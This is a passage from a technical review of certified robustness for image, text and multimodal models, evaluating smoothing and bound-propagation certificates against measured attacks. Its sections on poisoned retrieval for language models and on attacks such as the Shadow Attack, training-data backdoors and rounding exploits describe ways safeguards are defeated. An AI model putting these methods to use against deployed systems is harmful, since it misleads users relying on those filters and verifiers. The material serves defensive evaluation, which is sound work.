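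The mathematics results give another reason for doubt. If a problem's answer depends on every number in it, changing "five" to "six" should change the answer. A valid certificate against changing any one word would prove that the model gives the same answer to both versions, so the model must get at least one wrong. An average radius above one word is therefore hard to reconcile with a model that uses the numbers.

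Even a valid certificate has the same difficulty if it allows arbitrary word changes. Swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a review, and rewriting 30% of a passage can add the fact a user is searching for, in which case the passage should rank higher. Limiting swaps to a list of synonyms avoids this problem but leaves out most of what an attacker can write.

### Text and images together

Some attacks change an image and its text at once. Separate image and text certificates don't cover these attacks, because each assumes that the other input stays fixed. Suppose a safety filter blocks a post if it flags more than half of the post's noisy copies, and it flags 90% of the copies of a harmful post. If the worst image change alone lowers that share to 60%, and the worst text change alone does too, the filter is certified against each change separately. Both changes together might still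 lower the share to 30%, in which case the filter wouldn't block the post.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, prove a bound that covers image and text changes together. They add Gaussian noise to the image and replace text tokens at random. For each noisy pair, they calculate the ratio of its likelihood under the attacked input to its likelihood under the clean one. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, this ratio is the product of an image ratio and a text ratio. The worst filter consistent with the observed share flags the pairs with the lowest ratios. For text alone, many copies have the same ratio, which makes the cut-off awkward to calculate. The image noise breaks these ties, so a program can find a single cut-off by repeated halving.

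They tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels image-text pairs safe or unsafe. They used a set of hateful memes to build 400 pairs in which the image and text each look safe alone but are unsafe together. On 100 of these, chosen because at least one method could certify them, the joint method gave an average image radius of 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token, compared with 3.99 for smoothing the image alone. The average text budget was 3.07 appended tokens, but 0.33 tokens if the attacker could change any part of the text.

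These radii depend heavily on an unusual threshold. The smoothed filter calls a pair unsafe if LLaVA-Guard flags more than 0.0046% of noisy copies, or about one in 22,000. For an image-only attack, the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big),$$

where p is the share of copies flagged and τ is the threshold. With σ = 1, a pair flagged in exactly half of its copies gets a radius of 3.91 at this threshold, and zero at the usual threshold of one half. The guarantee covers only "unsafe" verdicts, and a filter this sensitive may block many harmless posts, so its certificates need a false-alarm rate beside them. The full calculation also takes about 500 seconds per input on a high-end GPU, compared with 156 for the image alone.

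### Keeping poisoned documents out of an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a few planted pages that rank highly for one question can make up most of the text the language model reads for it, however large the database is. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on two undefended language models and three question-answering datasets. With about 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the attacker's chosen wrong answer appeared 18% to 48% of the time. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy fell from 61% to 26%.

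*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two defences for the retrieval step. RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings of every possible group of, say, three fragments. It runs a separate search for each combination of fragments and returns the documents that appear most often across these searches.

The analysis assumes that a group is harmful only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. Five fragments form 10 groups of three. If two fragments are poisoned, 3 of the 10 groups contain both, so the clean groups win the vote. If three are poisoned, 7 groups are harmful and the guarantee fails. Several poisoned documents make the condition stricter. With two poisoned fragments in each, five fragments are enough against two such documents but not against three, and the paper's attacks use three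 documents per query.

Whether that assumption holds depends on the query. Suppose a poisoned fragment has a similarity of 0.9 to the query, and the document's other fragments have 0.1. A group of three fragments then averages 0.37 with one poisoned fragment and 0.63 with two. One poisoned fragment is harmless if honest results score 0.5, but it is enough to outrank them if the query has few good matches and they score 0.3. An attacker who writes the whole document can also poison every fragment.

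RAGMask hides one stretch of a retrieved document at a time. If hiding a stretch sharply lowers the document's similarity to the query, RAGMask removes it, then ranks the documents again. This reduced attack success in tests but has no guarantee. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither defence can stop a document that simply says "The capital of France is Berlin", because such a document really is relevant to the question.

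PRA-RAG combines the retrieved texts instead. In the main experiments, it takes eight texts, forms all 56 groups of three, and joins the embeddings in each group into one long vector. It then picks the group at the center of the smallest ball that holds more than half of the 56 vectors, an idea borrowed from center smoothing. The language model receives a weighted average of that group's three embeddings.

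PRA-RAG's proof requires more than half of the groups to be clean. With one of the eight texts poisoned, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but with two poisoned, only 20 are. The guarantee therefore covers only one poisoned text, although the stated poisoning rate of 20% works out to 1.6 texts. The bounds are also very wide. Under attack, the average certified movement ranged from 48 to 134 degrees, out of a possible 180. The theorem limits the movement of the joined vectors, not of the average that the model takes as input. Attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time in the main tests, so PRA-RAG may well be a good defence, but the certificate doesn't account for the low success rate.

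*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) targets the false but relevant documents that RAGPart and RAGMask let through. It runs a separate language model on the question alone and then with each document, and records how each document changes the model's internal vector. It then subtracts the average change, discards the documents whose changes are furthest from the majority, and keeps at most half of the retrieved set.

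Quan and colleagues prove that their defense removes every poisoned document if honest documents form a majority and cluster together, and every poisoned document is far enough from every honest one. With ten retrieved documents, the guarantee covers up to four poisoned ones. But a defender can't check the separation condition for a real query without knowing which documents are poisoned, and the paper acknowledges that a false document may not satisfy it. An accurate document that contradicts several outdated ones could also look like the outlier.

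| Defence | What the proof bounds | Poisoned documents allowed | Does the guarantee reach the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGPart | Which documents the search returns | Depends on the number of poisoned fragments; two documents in the example above | No |
| RAGMask | Nothing | No proven number | No |
| PRA-RAG | Movement of the combined embedding | One of eight retrieved | No |
| RAGSentinel | Which retrieved documents remain | Fewer than half of those retrieved | No |

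If RAGPart's assumptions hold, the language model receives the same documents as it would without the attack. RAGSentinel's guarantee is weaker in this respect, because poisoned documents may push useful ones out of the retrieved set before the filter runs.

RobustRAG, a method from 2024, does certify the answer. It generates a separate response from each retrieved document and combines them, so a few poisoned documents can affect only a few responses. Pathmanathan and colleagues object that the method requires the search to return many good documents that can each answer the question alone. That rules out questions whose answer must be pieced together from several sources. Generating the extra responses also takes time. In tests by Tan and colleagues, RobustRAG needed about 26 to 27 seconds per question, compared with 6 for PRA-RAG.

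## Why is certified robustness so much smaller than measured robustness?

Certificates usually cover much smaller changes than those a system withstands in tests. DualShield's certified radius, for instance, is 0.30, but its test attacks had norms of 40 or more. If certified and measured accuracy are for the same system, inputs and perturbation set, the true robust accuracy lies between them. A loose proof makes certified accuracy too low, and an attack that misses the worst case makes measured accuracy too high. In many published comparisons, though, the two figures come from different systems or different norms, so the true value may not lie between them.

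### Proof and attack on the same embeddings

Xia and colleagues evaluated both the certified and the measured robustness of CLIP, using their two added networks and noise of σ = 0.5. They count an image as protected if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the clean image's embedding stays above 0.5. The attacker has full access to the encoder and the added networks, and searches for the change that lowers this similarity most.

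| L2 radius | Provably protected | Protected under PGD | Protected under APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94.3% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.5 | 37.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.8% | not tested | not tested |
| 1 | at most 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | at most 0.8% | 100% | 98.0% |
| 4 | at most 0.8% | 98.8% | 58.2% |
| 8 | at most 0.8% | 79.8% | 5.4% |
| 16 | at most 0.8% | 34.2% | 0.6% |

By interpolation between these values, the proof covers half of the images up to a radius of about 0.45, and APGD defeats half of them at about 4.6. The radius at which the best possible attack would defeat half of the images lies between these two, a tenfold range. With plain PGD as the only attack, the upper end would have been about 13, so using APGD removed roughly two-thirds of the apparent gap.

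The proof also limits the radius that can be certified for any encoder. A cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.75, so the certified radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)), where S is the average agreement between noisy and clean embeddings. With 10,000 noisy copies and a proper correction for sampling error, Φ⁻¹(S) can't exceed 3.2, so at σ = 0.5 the radius can't exceed 0.5 × (3.20 − 0.67) = 1.26. Certifying a radius of 2, where 98% of images withstand APGD, would take about 4.7 million noisy copies of each image, all with embeddings that agree perfectly with the clean one.

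A better proof could certify a larger radius from the same samples, but not much larger. An image with CLIP's average certified radius of 0.455 has an S of about 0.94. A hypothetical encoder would have the same S if it returned the clean embedding for 92.5% of the noisy copies and an embedding turned by 120 degrees for the rest, with a flat boundary between the two groups. An attack of size 0.72 would make the two groups equal in size, which would turn the average embedding by 60 degrees and lower the cosine similarity to 0.5. Therefore, no proof that uses only S can certify more than 0.72 for that image. Getting closer to 4.6 would require a proof that uses more information about the encoder.

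The gap also differs between encoders. For EVA-CLIP, the halfway point is about 0.38 for the proof and 1.3 for APGD, which is between three and four times larger. The order of the encoders can depend on whether they are ranked by certified radius or by performance under attack. SigLIP 2, the third encoder tested, has a larger average certified radius than CLIP (0.514 against 0.455), but APGD at radius 4 leaves only 45.8% of its embeddings protected, compared with 58.2% of CLIP's.

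### Does moving the embedding test the label?

Classification results from the same paper look far better. With the trained head for 50 ImageNet classes, CLIP's accuracy under APGD is 86.8% at radius 0.5, 87.0% at radius 1 and 86.2% at radius 16. Noise alone lowered accuracy from 95.9% to about 87%, so the attacks reduced it very little further.

Accuracy that stays flat while the attack budget grows 32-fold is hard to believe as a measure of robustness. An attacker with a large enough budget can replace the photo of a dog with a photo of a cat, so accuracy has to fall eventually. The attacks probably aren't optimized to change the predicted class, since they lower the similarity between the new embedding and the clean one and never use the label.

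If the embedding has a third dimension that neither "dog" nor "cat" uses, the photo at (0.8, 0.6) can move far without changing its label. Moving it to (0.4, 0.3, 0.87) turns it by 60 degrees, but its similarity to "dog" (0.4) is still higher than its similarity to "cat" (0.3). A turn of just over 8 degrees towards "cat" would have changed the label. With 50 classes and a linear head, at most 49 directions affect the ranking, and CLIP's embedding has hundreds of dimensions. An attack that only tries to move the embedding can therefore use most of its budget on directions that don't affect the ranking.

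A proper test would try to raise the score of the strongest wrong class above that of the right one. It would also average each gradient over many noisy copies, because the system's answer depends on such an average. Xia and colleagues don't say how many copies their attacks used. In Waseda and colleagues' tests, label-based attacks at 4/255 left adversarially trained CLIP encoders with an average accuracy of 22% to 26%. Those attacks have an L2 norm of at most 6.1 on images of this size. The tasks were harder, but 86% at a norm of 16 is still very likely an overestimate.

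Certified accuracy at radius 1 is 50.0%, so the apparent gap between measured and certified accuracy is 37 points. We can't tell how much of that gap comes from the proof without running the right attack.

### Converting between norms

Smoothing certificates use the L2 norm, while most attacks on image encoders use L∞. For an image with d pixel values, the two are related by

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

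An L2 certificate of radius R therefore covers every L∞ change of up to R/√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is 388, so an L2 radius of 0.3 covers L∞ changes of up to 0.3/388, or about 0.2/255, which is a fifth of one grey level. Even the smallest budget in the adversarial training experiments, 1/255, would need an L2 radius of 1.52, which exceeds the ceiling of 1.26 calculated above.

The conversion depends on image size. On a 32 × 32 colour image, √d is only 55, so the same radius of 0.3 guarantees about 1.4/255. L2 radii for small and large images therefore shouldn't be ranked together.

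The formula gives the largest L∞ cube that fits inside the L2 ball, so the L2 certificate alone cannot guarantee a larger one. A direct L∞ proof might still certify more, because the region where the answer stays the same may extend well beyond the ball. Xia and colleagues list the restriction to L2 as a limitation of their method.

### Eight copies instead of 10,000

The tests on vision-language models average over only eight noisy copies, too few for a certificate, so their results are empirical. The tests use noise with σ = 0.25 and an L∞ attack budget of 16/255. On a 224 × 224 image, a perturbation within that budget can have an L2 norm of up to 24, about 90 times CLIP's average certified radius at this noise level.

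Xia and colleagues smoothed LLaVA's original encoder and the adversarially trained FARE and TeCoA encoders. For all three, they reused the added networks trained for the original encoder. The attack in the table, FOA, is meant to make the model give an answer that fits a different picture chosen by the attacker. Each attack cell gives accuracy, then how often the attacker got that answer.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 16/255 | Classes, clean | Classes, 16/255 | Classes, 32/255 |
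|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 1% / 94% | 92.4% | 3.8% / 81.0% | 3.6% / 78.6% |
| Original, smoothed | 92% | 65% / 6% | 92.4% | 87.2% / 0.2% | 35.2% / 24.2% |
| FARE | 85% | 19% / 51% | 93.4% | 24.8% / 39.8% | 10.4% / 64.2% |
| FARE, smoothed | 85% | 43% / 14% | 93.4% | 66.2% / 1.0% | 48.4% / 19.2% |
| TeCoA | 76% | 21% / 37% | 88.2% | 29.0% / 20.0% | 12.0% / 29.6% |
| TeCoA, smoothed | 75% | 39% / 10% | 88.2% | 58.8% / 0.8% | 32.0% / 9.6% |

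Smoothing helped every encoder and barely reduced clean accuracy. At 16/255, the smoothed original encoder did best by a wide margin. At 32/255, its accuracy fell to 35.2%, and smoothed FARE, which combines adversarial training with smoothing, did better. The captioning test used only 100 images and the classification test 500 images from ten classes, so small differences mean little.

The added networks account for only part of the gain. In the classification test at 16/255, averaging eight noisy copies without the networks raised accuracy under FOA from 3.8% to 70.4%. In a third test, the model answered science questions about pictures. Smoothing raised its accuracy under FOA from 22% to 43%, compared with 54% on clean images, but the model could often infer the answer from the question's text.

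These attacks may not come close to the worst case. In the experiment on CLIP, APGD used perturbations with an L2 norm of 16 and pushed the similarity below 0.5 for all but 0.6% of images. In the classification test on LLaVA, FOA could use a norm of up to 24, yet the smoothed encoder's average similarity to the clean embedding stayed at 0.60. The two experiments used different noise levels, and FOA moves the embedding towards a target rather than just away from the clean one. But Xia and colleagues ran FOA with its original settings, which were chosen for undefended models, and an attack tuned to the smoothed system might do much better.

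Similarity under attack is also a poor way to compare encoders. In the classification test, TeCoA's embeddings kept an average similarity of 0.63, slightly above the smoothed original's 0.60. But LLaVA classified only 29.0% of the attacked images correctly with TeCoA, compared with 87.2% with the smoothed original. Xia and colleagues suggest that adversarial training shifts the embeddings away from those the language model was trained on. Or TeCoA's embeddings of different images may lie closer together, in which case a similarity of 0.63 may not be enough to tell the images apart.

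Resistance to attacks doesn't imply resistance to noise. Random noise with σ = 0.25 lowered LLaVA's classification accuracy from 92.4% to 80.4% with the original encoder, from 93.4% to 72.8% with FARE and from 88.2% to 59.2% with TeCoA, the last two both adversarially trained. A smoothing certificate depends on how well the encoder handles noise, so an adversarially trained encoder can resist attacks well and still receive a small certified radius.

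### A fair comparison of certified training

Bound propagation uses no noise, so the certified network and the deployed one can be identical. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) uses this to compare training methods on equal terms. (This is a different Mao from the one who introduced TeCoA.) Earlier papers often copied the published scores of competing methods, even when the verifiers and time limits differed, and tuned older methods poorly. *CTBENCH* trains every method on the same seven-layer network, searches for good settings for each, and uses one verifier for all of them.

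The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photos in ten classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, then accuracy under attack. EDAC is a stronger form of adversarial training than plain PGD.

| Training | L∞ budget 2/255 | L∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, PGD | 88.7% / about 0% / 72.4% | 78.7% / about 0% / 35.9% |
| Adversarial, EDAC | 89.2% / about 0% / 72.4% | 79.0% / about 0% / 42.5% |
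| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% / 56.1% | 48.5% / 35.3% / 35.5% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% / 65.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% / 36.1% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% / 67.7% | 54.3% / 35.4% / 36.0% |

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differ by less than one percentage point for every network with certified training. The true robust accuracy of these networks on the test images lies between those two values, so it is known almost exactly, and it is low.

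We know very little about the true robustness of the adversarially trained networks. "About 0%" means that the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true success rate for the verifier of up to about 26%. The EDAC network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 could be anywhere from almost nothing to 42.5%.

The verifier runs out of time because some ReLUs can be either on or off within the perturbation set. On handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues found about three times as many of these ReLUs after EDAC training as after IBP training.

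At large perturbation budgets, the lead of newer methods shrank when methods were tuned fairly. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255 was 0.47 points higher than that of IBP, a much older method, in the original papers, but 0.13 points higher in *CTBENCH*. Newer methods still have a clear advantage at 2/255, where MTL-IBP leads IBP by 8.4 points.

Kaulen and colleagues reached the same conclusion for large budgets after a broader search over settings. They also note that researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the test images they use for the final score. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. Each certificate is still valid for its own image, but the published percentages are probably too high as predictions for new images.

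### The best scores on one benchmark

RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, uses CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 for its main list. The best network there, from 2024, is 93.7% accurate on clean images and 73.7% accurate under the strongest attacks known against it. It is a very large network, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

The highest certified accuracy at the same budget in a comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.4%. It belongs to SortNet, which uses a special design that provably limits how far its outputs can move. Among ordinary ReLU networks, the best is their own AD-CERT, the method that learns from an adversarially trained teacher, with 35.8%. RobustBench's leader and AD-CERT are 38 points apart, but most of that gap has little to do with loose bounds:

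| Network and measure | Accuracy | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench leader, under attack | 73.7% | |
| Seven-layer network with EDAC training, under attack | 42.5% | 31.2 points |
| Seven-layer network with AD-CERT training, under attack | 36.7% | 5.8 points |
| The same AD-CERT network, certified | 35.8% | 0.9 points |

The first drop comes from using a much smaller network and less data, and perhaps from differences in training. The second comes from making the network easy to verify. Only the last is the difference between robustness measured by an attack and robustness proved for the same network.

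Attacked scores may also fall further under stronger attacks. One RobustBench entry scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, higher than the current leader's score, until a stronger attack lowered it to 73.1%. Another fell from 71.3% to 64.2%. RobustBench therefore accepts attacks tailored to a particular defence and lists the lowest accuracy found so far.

### What better proofs could close

A perfect verifier could raise AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 8/255 by at most 0.9 points. More computing time doesn't seem to help such networks much either. Kaulen and colleagues cut the verifier's time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, and the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy stayed the same.

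There is more to gain at smaller perturbation budgets. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, also uses an adversarially trained teacher to train a certifiable network, but the network learns to match the teacher's internal features instead of its predictions. When Melis and colleagues tested this method at 2/255, the network kept 70.0% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could certify only 59.8%. AD-CERT had 68.4% accuracy under attack and 65.2% certified accuracy. De Palma's network may well be more robust, but it is harder to verify, and a better verifier could reverse the certified ranking.

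Better verifiers could help adversarially trained networks most. If a verifier could handle these networks, developers wouldn't have to give up accuracy to get a certificate, and they might also recover some of the 31 points lost by using small networks. Current verifiers are far from this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a set of hard problems from certified training, and at least 17 of them have no answer in its results. For two others, only one tool found a proof, after 298 and 481 seconds.

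Developers can instead design large networks for which a simple proof is tight. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this for the L2 norm. To keep the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants tight, it uses orthogonal layers and replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with steps that shift features sideways. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. LipNeXt has between one and two billion, and its results kept improving with size. On ImageNet, it raises certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. On a 224 × 224 image, however, that radius only guarantees robustness to L∞ perturbations of up to 0.66/255.

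## What does a certificate leave out?

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. *Position*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Cullen and three colleagues, objects to the common description of this radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the system has mislabelled a photo, a different answer may be the correct one.

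### Certifying a wrong answer

*Position* gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input. Suppose it answers "dog" with probability 0.75 for every image. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives each image a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.34. The certificate is true because the majority answer never changes. But if the images come from ten equally common classes, the classifier is right only 10% of the time.

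Certified accuracy would show that this classifier performs poorly, because it counts only correct answers and would also be 10%. But it requires labelled test images, and a door lock has no label for the face in front of it.

The same thing can happen when a system matches an attacked query. The face verification example had a threshold of 63 degrees, σ = 0.5 and S = 0.97, where S measures how well an embedding withstands noise. The genuine photo was 26 degrees from the stored one and had a certified radius of 0.31. Suppose an impostor makes a large change to a photo and gets its embedding to within 20 degrees of the victim's. If this embedding withstands noise equally well, the same formula gives the false match a certified radius of 0.39, which is larger than the genuine photo's.

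Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built such attacks on image classifiers. Their Shadow Attack makes a large but smooth change to the image and limits shifts in colour, so the picture still looks natural. To get a large certified radius, it searches for a change that makes the network give the same wrong answer on 400 noisy copies at once. The network labelled one attacked image of a black swan "hook", with a large certified radius. The table shows average certified radii for natural images and for attacked, mislabelled ones.

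| Noise σ | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | not tested | not tested |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger radii at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were larger only at σ = 0.25, and only slightly. The ImageNet attack tried just ten wrong classes per image to save computation, so trying more might have produced larger radii.

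Bound propagation has the same weakness. On networks certified at 8/255, about 33% of attacked images received a wrong label with a certificate, while 28% to 29% of natural images received the right label with one. A large radius is therefore not a reliable sign that nobody has tampered with an image. Ghiasi and colleagues note that the certificates remain technically correct, because the attack makes changes larger than the certified radius.

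### Changes outside the perturbation set

Even a slight change in brightness can fall outside an L2 certificate, so most everyday edits have no guarantee, and they cause errors without an attacker. Liu and colleagues tested a CLIP classifier that labelled 92.0% of food pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 87.4% with JPEG compression and 79.3% with a frost effect, averaged over several strengths of each. Larger CLIP encoders were mostly less stable than smaller ones, but in Meta's DINOv2 family the larger encoder was more stable. Fine-tuning CLIP on compressed images made its embeddings more stable with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images, so training can help with such edits even when no certificate covers them.

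Medical images can be affected too. In *Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026), heavy noise lowered the cosine similarity between clean and altered chest X-rays to 0.33 for one encoder. Changes in brightness or contrast lowered it to 0.39 and 0.41 for two others. The paper calls these brightness and contrast settings the mildest, but they are severe because they keep only 30% of the brightness or 20% of the contrast. The classifiers built on these encoders were also weak on clean images, scoring 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

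Rotation and cropping change nearly every pixel value, so they usually fall outside the set too. For example, after hardening with DualShield, the hash SSCD had the largest certified radius its test could produce, but a slight rotation or crop still let most images escape detection.

An attacker can also make changes that are obvious but look innocent. Kakizaki and Yoshida (2019), in *Adversarial Image Translation*, trained an image generator to change people's hair colour or add makeup or glasses in ways that made a face recognition network mistake them for someone else. About 90% of the attacks succeeded when the attacker had full access to the network. About 30% of the altered images also fooled a different network, and success rose to roughly 70% to 90% when the attacker trained a copy of the target by querying it. 76.6% of human reviewers said the original and altered photos showed the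 same person.

Kakizaki and Yoshida claim that these images bypass certified defences, but their evidence is indirect. They compared the size of their changes with the certified radii of a smoothed classifier and didn't report attacking it. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the radii were all below 630, which is about the most that their 1,000 noisy copies could certify. Changes to hair colour had an average size of 14,739, far outside the certificate. The figures for makeup and glasses are in the millions, but no change to an image of this size can have an L2 norm above about 99,000, so those figures must be wrong or in different units. A change outside the certified radius also doesn't necessarily fool the classifier. The Shadow Attack is better evidence, because it did fool smoothed classifiers.

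Defenders can certify robustness to some of these changes by choosing a different perturbation set. For example, they can describe a rotation by its angle and prove that the answer holds for every angle up to some limit. Changes to someone's hair or makeup are much harder to describe with a few numbers.

### When the embedding ought to move

A perturbation set can also be too large. If a change inside the set turns one object into another, the embedding should move, but a certificate requires it to stay where it was.

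Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this on MNIST's handwritten digits. They attacked a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each image, a program found the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within that limit. People then labelled the altered images, and an attack counted as successful if at least about 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

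The automated attack changed the human label for 37% of the images, and altering digits by hand changed it for 88%. The certified network's label matched the human label on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the manual ones. These low scores follow almost directly from the certificate, because a network that provably keeps its label must differ from people whenever they change theirs. If people change their label on 88% of images, the network can match them on at most about 12%.

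*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that networks trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended networks to changes that alter what people see in an image but not the network's output. Image search would have the same problem. If an encoder provably keeps every image within 0.4 of a "3" close to the embedding of that "3", a search with an altered image in that range that people now read as a "5" may still return threes.

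For photographs, current certified radii are probably too small for this to matter much. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of L2 norm 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of norm 22. But the problem could appear at smaller radii in tasks that depend on fine detail. Adversarial training reduced CLIP's accuracy much more on car models than on broad classes, and this may be a mild form of the same problem.

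There is no simple way to define the perturbation set correctly. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as the classification task itself, because one could use such a distance to classify any image perfectly from its nearest neighbour. An encoder is an attempt to learn such a distance, so an ideal perturbation set for testing an encoder would require something like a perfect encoder.

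### Poisoned training data

Every certificate discussed so far takes the trained network as given. An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule such as "accept any face with a yellow sticker". The trained network may then accept a stranger with the sticker on 99.9% of noisy copies. With σ = 0.5, the false match would have a certified radius of about 1.5. The certificate would be valid, because small pixel changes wouldn't remove the sticker's effect.

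The CLIP backdoors mentioned earlier are real attacks of this type, though not on certified encoders. Some researchers have developed separate certificates against poisoning, which limit how many training examples the attacker may change. Such a certificate says nothing about pixel changes, just as a pixel certificate says nothing about training data. (The same applies to poisoned documents in a gallery, which need a proof of their own.)

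### Rounding and coding errors

Unlike the omissions described so far, numerical errors can make a certificate false. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after most operations. This rounding can make the computed radius slightly larger than the true one.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for inputs in the resulting gap. Their attack finds the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, moves almost exactly as far as the computed radius allows, and then tries many inputs that differ only in their last few digits. When ordinary software measured the size of the change, the attack found a counterexample inside the radius for more than half of the inputs to random linear classifiers. For classifiers of handwritten digits, it succeeded on up to 23% of inputs with a linear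 model and up to 15% with a neural network. When a counterexample also required proof that the true size of the change was within the radius, the attack still succeeded, but less often.

Linear classifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding error because their certified radius is exact, so any overestimate extends past the decision boundary. For neural networks, the certified radius is usually smaller than the true one, which leaves some room for error. Subtracting a small constant from every radius isn't a safe fix because the error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues still found successful attacks within some radii after subtracting 0.1. They recommend computing the radius with interval arithmetic that always rounds outward.

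Rounding errors create a further difficulty for randomized smoothing, because its proof makes no assumptions about the network and so must hold even for one that reacts to those errors. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) points out that a computer also never samples exactly from a Gaussian distribution, and it proposes a smoothing procedure that accounts for these errors.

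Ordinary mistakes may matter more in practice than rounding attacks. A mistake can change a guarantee noticeably, whereas a rounding attack may depend on a difference in the thirteenth decimal place. Several methods in earlier sections had such mistakes, including a wrongly squared denominator, a missing correction for sampling error, and a deployed system that averaged eight noisy copies when its certificate used 10,000.

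### Inputs with no certificate

Certified accuracy is an average over test inputs, but an attacker can choose which input to attack. In Xia and colleagues' caption retrieval test, at least 89% of photos had no certificate for a correct top caption at radius 0.25.

A missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists, but a system still has to handle inputs without one. It can answer without a guarantee, refuse to answer, or ask a person to check. Refusing would make a search engine with so few certificates almost unusable, and attackers could trigger refusals on purpose.

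### Do published certificates help attackers?

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, argue that certificates can make a system easier to attack. Their attack uses the certified radius in two ways:

1. While the answer is still correct, the radius shows how far the attacker can move without changing it. The attack skips that region and takes a step just beyond it, in the direction in which the network's confidence falls fastest.
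2. Once the answer is wrong, the radius at the new point shows how far the attacker can move while keeping it wrong. The attack moves back towards the original image by slightly less than that distance, then repeats.

The second stage makes the change smaller and therefore harder to notice. The table compares this attack with PGD on smoothed classifiers (σ = 0.5). The last three columns are medians over successful attacks.

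| Dataset and attack | Success rate | L2 size | Excess over certified radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, using certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.2 s |
| ImageNet, using certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 4.5 s |
| ImageNet, PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% | 51.5 s |

On CIFAR-10, where the success rates are nearly equal, using certificates made the median change about 10% smaller. Spread evenly over the image, that is 3.8 grey levels per pixel value instead of 4.2, which hardly anyone would notice. The difference looks larger on ImageNet partly because the new attack failed on twice as many images there, and its median leaves out those failures, which were probably harder to attack. Cullen and colleagues also used 500 images to choose settings for their own ImageNet attack and only 50 for PGD, because PGD takes so long.

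The experiment assumes a powerful attacker who can compute gradients through the smoothed vote, knows or can estimate σ, and gets a new certificate for every altered image. Publishing one certificate per photo in a gallery would reveal much less. Keeping certificates secret wouldn't help against an attacker who has the whole network and can compute them anyway.

Hiding the radius could matter for an online service that returns one with each answer. But if the service still reports each class's share of the votes, anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend releasing only the predicted class. They didn't test how well this works, and they note that an attacker could still train a substitute model.

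None of these attacks invalidates a certificate, because all the altered images lie outside the certified radius. Evaluators can also use the method, since they need strong attacks to find out how loose a proof is. The median excess of 56% on CIFAR-10 is far smaller than the tenfold gap for CLIP embeddings, but the two experiments measured different things.

### The case for norm-bounded certificates

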